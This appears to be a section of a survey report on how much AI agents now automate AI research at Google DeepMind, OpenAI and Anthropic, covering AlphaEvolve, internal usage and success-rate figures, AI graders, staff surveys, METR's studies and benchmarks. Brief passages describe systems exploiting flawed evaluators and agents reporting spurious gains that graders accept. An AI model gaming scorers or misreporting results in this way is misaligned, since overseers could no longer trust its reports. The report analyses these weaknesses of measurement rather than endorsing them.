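Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gives its models much less freedom than Anthropic gave its agents, but more of its results have gone into use. The system improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection:

1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a simple program that solves it badly, along with an evaluator, a second program that scores any proposed solution.
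2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt for Google's Gemini models.
3. The models write changes to the code. In the original version, a fast model supplied many ideas and a more powerful one supplied fewer, better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

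*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) both describe this division of labour, the first concentrating on the user's part and the second on the evolving population of programs. Keeping only the best program would soon stall the search, because a mediocre program may be a few changes away from an excellent one. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves some variety, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. For example, it can let separate groups of programs evolve side by side, or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

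AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI development was improving a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies the large matrices (tables of numbers) used in training Gemini, cutting each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The best way to cut depends on the hardware. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve was given no information about the hardware. It proposed rules for choosing tiles, received the running times, and found rules that beat those of human experts.

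Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that. The work took days of automated experiments, whereas experts would have needed weeks. Because Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, the system helped to train its own successors, though it only shortened their training slightly and did not make them more capable.

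The table lists this and other changes inside Google. The first four come from the 2025 announcement, and the last two from Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Where | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini training | Rules for dividing up matrix multiplications | Kernel 23% faster; training time down 1% |
| Data centres | Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
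| FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models | Low-level instructions for GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| TPUs, Google's own AI chips | An arithmetic circuit, from which it removed unnecessary bits | Google built the change into an upcoming chip |
| Spanner, Google's database | Rules for merging stored data | 20% less surplus writing to storage |
| Caches (small, fast memory) | Rules for what to discard | Two days' work instead of months |

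### What has followed since 2025

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next chips. Outside companies had also begun to use it. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

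Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve for slower searches. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) described using it to lower the known upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU, and each new program started from the best solution its parent had found. OpenAI's models have since settled the matrix multiplication question, but the example shows that AlphaEvolve's loop works with experiments that take hours as well as seconds.

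AlphaEvolve is the strongest published evidence that agents' work has moved beyond the experimental stage. Google had used its scheduling rule for more than a year before announcing the system. Google also adopted a change AlphaEvolve made to a chip, which companies don't usually do just as a demonstration. However, the evidence covers a narrow kind of work, because AlphaEvolve can improve only what somebody can express as a program and score automatically.

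Writing the evaluator can also be the hard part. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first version of a goal may take an afternoon, while a version without loopholes emerges only after the system has exploited several flawed versions. Google DeepMind has reported the engineering time that AlphaEvolve saved, but neither announcement gives the price of the computing behind those results.

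Anthropic's researchers think evolutionary search of this kind is the wrong approach for most research. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues came to prefer agents that diagnose their own failures. An evolutionary search uses only the score. If a promising idea fails because one setting made training unstable, the search may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent could read the training log, fix the setting and run the experiment again. This objection has less force for Google's kernels, because a poor score there usually means only that the program is slow. It is serious for experiments on training methods, where good ideas often fail at first because of minor, fixable problems.

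### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In the Anthropic and Google cases, people posed the problem and supplied the scoring measure. Contributing an idea to the pretraining of a frontier model would be a bigger step for an agent, and OpenAI reported something close to this on 18 November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. Yet the interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

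"Helped to generate" could describe very different contributions. Codex may have proposed a change that nobody at OpenAI had considered, which would mean that agents had begun to do work OpenAI expects of its automated researcher. Or it may have run forty experiments and plotted the results, and a researcher looking at the plots had the insight, which would be good work for an intern. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what the insights were, what the researchers had asked for, and how many other suggestions they rejected. The finding about GPT-6 Astra concerns a sample of ideas, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from agents elsewhere in the model.

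OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

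Ideas from Codex may have helped to keep the decline going, but they probably didn't start it. The line bends in February 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra didn't come out until November. GPT-6 Astra came out between the two, and OpenAI's staff attribute its sampled ideas to people. Bigger training runs or better data could have started the decline, as could researchers testing more of their own ideas because agents ran the experiments for them.

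### Debugging at Anthropic

Much of AI research is debugging. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

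Nobody had written an evaluator for this task, but success was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or didn't. That makes debugging a good fit for agents even when the request is vague. It also makes the result easier to trust than a claim that one training recipe is better than another.

In April 2026 Claude also produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic offers the case as an example of work that would otherwise not have happened, so the estimate doesn't represent labour saved. The Rundown AI reports a third case, in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

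### From single cases to a success rate

One well-documented success is enough to show that something is possible, and Anthropic's project makes it hard to argue that agents can only carry out experiments that people have designed. But published successes don't show how often agents succeed. Suppose two companies each give their agents 100 research projects, and 60 succeed at the first company but only five at the second. If both publish their best three, readers will see much the same results from each, although only the first company could plan its research around the agents.

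The published successes don't show how often agents fail. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Agents have also failed on unpublished research questions that outsiders chose for them. Publishing mainly successes need not be dishonest, since scientists have long left most of their failed work unpublished.

Some announced successes also turn out later to be flawed. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument. Readers can search a published proof for such mistakes, but they can't check an insight about pretraining that a company keeps secret. Anthropic's supervision project is more useful as evidence because others can repeat the work using the code and datasets the company released.

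Agents could make the missing failures much easier to study. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every negative result and abandoned setting by default, which human researchers rarely do. Wen and colleagues want to use these logs to train future agents and to save other researchers from repeating the same mistakes. A developer could also publish the logs of every project it assigned in a given month, so that outsiders could count the failures.

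## Usage records and staff surveys from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Published cases leave out everyday failures, such as when a researcher asks an agent why a job crashed and gets a useless answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of these too, because their staff's agents run on the companies' own systems. Both began publishing summaries in 2026. OpenAI released reports in September and November, while Anthropic published figures on code in June and an index of Claude's share of AI research in September. Both companies have also asked staff how much the agents are worth to them.

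The records cover much more work than any showcase project, but the companies decide what to count, and they mostly count activity. OpenAI sorts the evidence in its November report into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Only the index measures whether the models improved.

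### Spending and running time

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, median use had passed $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The company put the October figure at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per researcher.

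OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the agents cost it less than this. The dollar figures also depend on how much text the agents process and the price of the model. When researchers switch to a newer, more expensive model, their spending rises even if they delegate no more work.

Even so, this use of computing power is evidence that the agents are useful, because the same chips could run experiments or serve paying customers. A company that lets the median roughly quadruple in two months presumably thinks it benefits. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had to run agents within a fixed computing budget, because someone who can use agents freely has little reason to ask whether the fourth one is worth the computing power it uses.

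Use is also very uneven. In August, researchers at the 90th percentile had usage worth more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. Fortune (2026) read this as a few people being comfortable with many agents while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day by the autumn. If those are the same sort of heavy users, the gap has hardly narrowed, although the typical researcher used far more in October than in August.

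The gap may reflect differences in people's jobs more than hesitancy about using agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A manager who spends most of the day in meetings would have a small bill even if they trusted the agents completely.

The agents' running time has also grown. Until June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. For October, The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. That is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. In June, OpenAI had reported more than 60 hours a day for the top 1% of Codex users at the company, so the average researcher in October was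 at about three-quarters of that level.

The increase from 3.1 to 5.7 may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures have different denominators. In August OpenAI divided agent time by human working time, while The Rundown AI's figure is an average per researcher. If researchers work ten hours a day, each works 1.25 standard eight-hour workdays, and 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher is equivalent to about 4.6 per human workday.

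In OpenAI's September data, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The count includes both the agents researchers started and the "subagents" those agents launched to handle parts of the work, so a peak of four could mean four separate assignments or one that an agent split up. Splitting up assignments can also increase running time without researchers handing over more of their work.

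### What researchers delegate

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list and measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the total.

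Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision such as "Stop the weight-decay experiments and give the chips to the new data mix" fits in a short sentence, but carrying it out might take many thousands of tokens. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes also produces a lot of text even if nothing happens. Agents could in principle make many of a laboratory's decisions and still use hardly any of their tokens for planning. OpenAI says plainly that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents don't make many of these decisions.

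The records on technical support are more persuasive because they don't depend on anyone's rating of an agent. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. (Fortune wrote that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI reports only one.) Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers with broken experiments had a strong interest in getting a working answer, and fewer of them asked colleagues for one, so agents are already a routine part of troubleshooting.

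OpenAI's count of experiments is harder to interpret. In August the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and it rose as use of Codex grew. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. Comparing heavy and light users of agents wouldn't isolate the agents' effect either, because the heavy users may already have been running more experiments. The Rundown AI pointed out in September that OpenAI was describing its own operation without a controlled comparison.

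Counting experiments also gives large and small ones equal weight. If agents make it easy to run twenty quick tests of a setting where a researcher would once have thought carefully and run two, the count rises tenfold. The twenty tests will sometimes find something the two would have missed, but other times they will only use more computing time.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates better indicate whether researchers can rely on agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

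The hours in OpenAI's September report are estimates of how long a person would need for each task. An agent might finish the same task in twenty minutes or run all night, so Fortune's description of the longer tasks as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours" is inaccurate. A task that an agent doesn't complete alone is not necessarily a failure. OpenAI's data include many tasks that succeeded after a person corrected or redirected the agent. Work that needs one correction is far from the scrap that Tunguz, an investor, describes when writing of engineers untangling "a 50% scrap rate" from agents that ran overnight.

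Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the results. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks, agents working at October's rate complete four or five of them unaided and save about 14 hours. Checking all ten at half an hour each takes five hours, which leaves a net saving of almost nine. At an hour and a half each, checking takes 15 hours, more than the agents save. At March's rate the agents would save only seven hours, so delegation would be worthwhile only if checking took less than about 40 minutes per task. This example ignores the value of half-finished work, but it shows why doubling the success rate can change which tasks are worth delegating.

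Results also differ widely between kinds of work, which averages don't show. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference means running a finished model, and its code has to produce correct output quickly on many chips at once. An agent checking a training run compares error curves and logs with what they should look like, and can report a problem without knowing how to solve it. An agent writing inference code has to produce a working solution, and a change that speeds up one part of the code may slow down or break another.

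A 75% failure rate would be acceptable in AlphaEvolve, because its evaluator discards bad code with almost no human effort. But a researcher who asks an agent for one complex change has to check the result, which would usually be bad. Better tests for inference code might therefore make agents much more useful even if their success rate per attempt stayed the same.

The differences between tasks also make the trend ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers' choice of tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, and inference coding, where they succeeded 25% of the time, increasing monitoring from 30% to 60% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 57%, even if the agents got no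 better at either.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would lower the average and hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI's data on agent use show a similar shift. By May 2026, 70.2% of users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour, and the share asking for more than eight hours' work had grown fastest, from a low base. OpenAI groups tasks by length, which reduces the problem, but a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job are still in the same group. The company could separate the two explanations by running October's agents on a sample of March's requests.

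Another problem is that OpenAI's September charts leave out tasks with unclear outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The charts also omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

### AI systems as graders

Nobody could read all of these sessions, so both companies use AI to grade them. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether Claude Code clearly succeeded at what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

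That is far above OpenAI's 46%, but it doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher. Anthropic groups its sessions by how difficult and open-ended the tasks are, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. Anthropic's hardest group can include a vague question that takes an hour to answer, such as why a job keeps crashing. The two companies' staff also delegate different work, and two different AI systems grade it.

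A grader that looks for corrections measures whether the user was satisfied at the time. If an agent reports a gain that is really a bug in the scoring code, and the researcher believes it, the grader will count the session as a success. Somebody may discover the mistake weeks later, when they try the idea in a larger model. This problem matters more for conclusions about what improves a model than for debugging, where the job either runs or doesn't. The grader can also count a successful session as a failure, because a researcher may redirect an agent after changing their mind about what they want.

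This kind of bias need not distort a trend if it stays constant, but it might change, because newer agents write more convincing reports and a company may upgrade the model that does the grading. People could check for this by grading a random sample themselves some months later, when they know which results held up.

Anthropic has also used its session records to test its models' research judgement. In sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude were working on an open-ended problem, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that proved unhelpful. It then showed various models only the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51%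 of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time.

Anthropic had deliberately chosen these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. To check whether the judge simply favoured AI suggestions, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Given both results, a researcher who always followed Mythos Preview's advice would do better more often than not only if more than about two-thirds of their own decisions were wrong turns. Few Anthropic researchers are likely to go wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests progress, since each model was tested on the same moments, but the results don't justify letting the model choose the direction of research. Claude might be more useful as a second opinion for researchers who already suspect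 they are stuck.

### Anthropic's code figures

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Given this timing, the agents very probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

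Claude probably wrote well over 80% of the code. Anthropic says that its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and that the lines it doesn't attribute include files that other software generates automatically. This explains why the two figures look inconsistent: if output rose eightfold and Claude wrote only 80% of it, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times everything a typical engineer merged in 2024, although engineers now mostly direct and review.

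The bigger problem is that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An agent may write 400 lines where a good engineer would have written 50, and it makes people willing to build tools they could have done without. The same inflation is visible across the software industry. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a fourteenfold increase in the annual rate. Few people would say that the output of useful software has grown as much.

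Anthropic also has some evidence on code quality, though it is softer. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, but not everyone agrees. Claude also reviews proposed changes for bugs before they are merged. When Anthropic applied this review to its past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had let through. The extra code is therefore probably not much worse than the old code, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the extra code was needed.

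### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers AI research and development as a whole, not just coding. It proposes that developers report how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's own result on the first measure received the most attention, and was the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure is for August, up from below 1% in February.

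Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. For example, if an engineer writes "Find out why the new data mix hurts the coding scores", and Claude chooses the comparisons, runs them and reports a cause, which the engineer checks, Claude has led the task. If the engineer tells Claude which comparison to run at each step, Claude has not led the task, even if it writes all the code. This distinction explains how Claude could write over 80% of the code in May but lead only a quarter of the work three months later.

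Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. If a team spends 50 hours on debugging, 30 on data preparation and 20 on reports, and Claude leads only the reports, its share is 20%, rather than the one in three it would be if every task counted equally. The weighting prevents a company from raising its score by automating many trivial chores, but it doesn't account for a task's importance. The decision to start a large training run may take one meeting, yet it commits thousands of chips for weeks.

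The result also depends on which working time is used for the weights. If the weights reflect the hours people spend on each task today, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, because people then spend less time on it. In the example, once people spend only two hours on the reports, Claude's share falls from 20% to about 2%, although it does the same work as before. Weights based on how long the work would take without AI avoid this problem, but those hours were never worked, so they have to be estimated.

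The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The index counts a task in full once Claude leads it, but not at all if Claude does large chunks of it under close direction. Moderate progress on many tasks just below that threshold could therefore move all of them across it within a few months. The index could also rise much more slowly if the remaining tasks are much further from the threshold, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

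Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index, which raises the same doubts as its grading of sessions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its internal risk teams' and wants them to monitor metrics like this one. Their monitoring would help most if they rated a sample of tasks themselves before seeing Claude's scores.

The percentages that the two companies report have different denominators, as the table shows.

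| Measure | Share of what | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code | Lines merged into the codebase | Attribution software | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic, session success | The most open-ended Claude Code sessions | A Claude model | 76% (May 2026) |
| OpenAI, task success without help | Delegated tasks worth two to four human hours | Estimate by OpenAI | 46% (October 2026) |
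| Anthropic, work that Claude leads | AI research and development, weighted by human time | Ratings, partly by Claude | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic's 26% is the most useful of these figures for judging how mature the agents are, even with its flaws. OpenAI can raise its success rate by delegating only what agents do well. Anthropic's index also covers work that nobody delegates, so avoiding hard tasks doesn't improve the score. If the 26% is roughly right, people at Anthropic were still leading, or at least closely directing, about three-quarters of the work in August.

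### What staff think the agents are worth

None of these records measure how much more research gets done with agents than without them. The simplest way to find out is to ask users. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

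The last condition is useful because it excludes the tools and clean-up jobs that people took on only because Claude made them easy. But the comparison is hard to imagine for someone who has changed their whole way of working. One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

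OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in return for three months' use of frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports. This gives an indirect estimate of uplift. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents is treating six people with agents as equal to ten without them. If output is proportional to the number of people, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with agents.

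Output may not rise in proportion to team size, however. Team members wait for the same chips and spend time coordinating, so the last four members of a ten-person team may add less than the first four. If output grew only with the square root of team size, six people would produce 77% as much as ten, and agents would need to raise the six people's output by a factor of only 1.3 to match the ten.

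Both results are well below Anthropic's fourfold, which on the simple assumption would correspond to giving up three-quarters of the team. OpenAI's staff might name a low figure even if their agents are excellent, because people don't like to trade away colleagues, especially for three months of anything, and some may have assumed that they could fall back on older models. Still, the question has the advantage that respondents must weigh agents against something whose value they know from experience. In a poll about "output", they can remember the times Claude saved them days of work and forget the times it made no progress. The OpenAI survey suggests that the typical gain in a team's useful work may be well under fourfold, but it can't settle the matter because the trade was hypothetical.

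### Why self-estimates need a check

A 2025 randomised trial by METR gives reason to distrust such estimates. METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks in codebases they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

This result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that more recent models speed developers up materially. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because they were skilled people estimating their own speed on familiar work they had just done. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.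 If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with much better tools, but the calculation shows that staff could greatly overestimate their gain and still have a large one.

METR's follow-up study shows how difficult it has become to measure AI's effect on developers' speed more reliably than by surveying them. The study randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it unaided. AI therefore helped less on the tasks that remained, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show.

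The other difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once. A task may take three hours from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's attention, while three other tasks run in the background. Timing each task separately is then misleading. METR now considers its original trial design unreliable for these reasons. The design would be even less reliable at OpenAI, where most researchers regularly run four or more agents at once.

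A company could avoid both problems by taking agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing what those teams achieved with the work of teams that kept them. No developer is eager to try this, and OpenAI's survey helps explain why, since the median respondent would rather lose 40% of the team than lose the agents. METR is exploring less disruptive methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, though this would again rely on one AI system to judge how much another had helped.

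## Tests with a fixed task and a score

Benchmarks avoid two weaknesses of the companies' own records. All models attempt the same tasks, so a change in what researchers delegate can't affect the result, and a program usually does the grading. But the need for automatic scoring limits benchmarks to well-specified tasks.

### How the benchmarks work

In a typical benchmark of research engineering, an agent starts with code that works badly or a model that needs more training. It gets a computer and a program that scores its work, and it can try as many changes as it likes within a time limit. The designers usually compare its final score with what human experts have achieved.

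Some of these tests quickly became too easy. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns the analysis and answers questions about the results. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that the best system scored 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, the top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

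PostTrainBench is harder and closer to what the large developers do. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to improve the model by post-training. It has no starter code and must choose the data and method itself. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, while the companies' own post-trained versions of the base models scored 51%. The agents were at a disadvantage, since the companies' teams surely used more than ten hours on one GPU.

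But the agents' own contribution was also smaller than their scores suggest. *To Train or To Game* points out that the base models score 18.1% with better prompts and no training (the "few-shot baseline"). Measured from that baseline, the agents achieved only 20–30% of the improvement that the companies did. These scores predate the success of Intology's Locus on a post-training test.

### Time horizons

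A score of 28% on one benchmark is hard to compare with 64% on another. METR addressed this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by expressing ability in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

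P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Somebody who needs an 80% success rate could therefore delegate only tasks a quarter as long as the headline number.

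| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but as in OpenAI's reports, the figure is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so they probably take longer than a company's own staff would, and an experienced insider might finish a 16-hour task in METR's collection in much less time.

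A model's even chance of success at its time horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps anyone who delegates work, provided they can learn which tasks belong to which group.

METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August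 it had published no estimate for any model newer than Mythos Preview.

This uncertainty matters most for the claim that progress has sped up. Anthropic says time horizons now double about every four months, down from every seven months. The estimate rose from an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is three doublings and fits the faster pace. But if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the doubling time would be about seven months, as before. The result for Mythos Preview favours the faster pace, but it falls in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable.

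The earlier estimates weren't precise either. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the progress of 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. But the long-run increase is far too large to be measurement error. From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew more than a thousandfold, while METR (2026) puts its usual error at about a factor of two in each direction.

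Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find a programmer who was free for a month. There may also be few suitable tasks, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, according to a reply in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

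### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same small research problem. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. Clark reports 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November and 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April, Mythos Preview had reached 52 times. Anthropic expects a skilled researcher to take four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

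Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair for this particular task. But the 13-fold difference in speed-up overstates how much better Claude is than the researcher. If training took an hour with the original code, it would take 15 minutes with the human's speed-up and just over a minute with Claude's, so the researcher would have removed most of the waiting time. The human figure also comes from at most a working day, so it doesn't show what a person could do in a week.

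More importantly, the result depends on how much the original code can be improved. A 52-fold gain is possible only if that code was very slow. Frontier developers have spent years optimising their own training code, and nobody expects an agent to make it 52 times as fast.

### The nanoGPT contest

The nanoGPT speedrun is a better test of whether agents can improve code that experts have already worked on. This public contest is to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error on eight GPUs in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

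METR (2026) graded these records by how non-obvious their ideas were. "Shallow" changes include upgrading a software library, "moderate" ones need some expertise, and "deep" ones are new ideas or unexpected uses of ideas from elsewhere. A "breakthrough" is new research that others adopt widely. Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest, counts as one because developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

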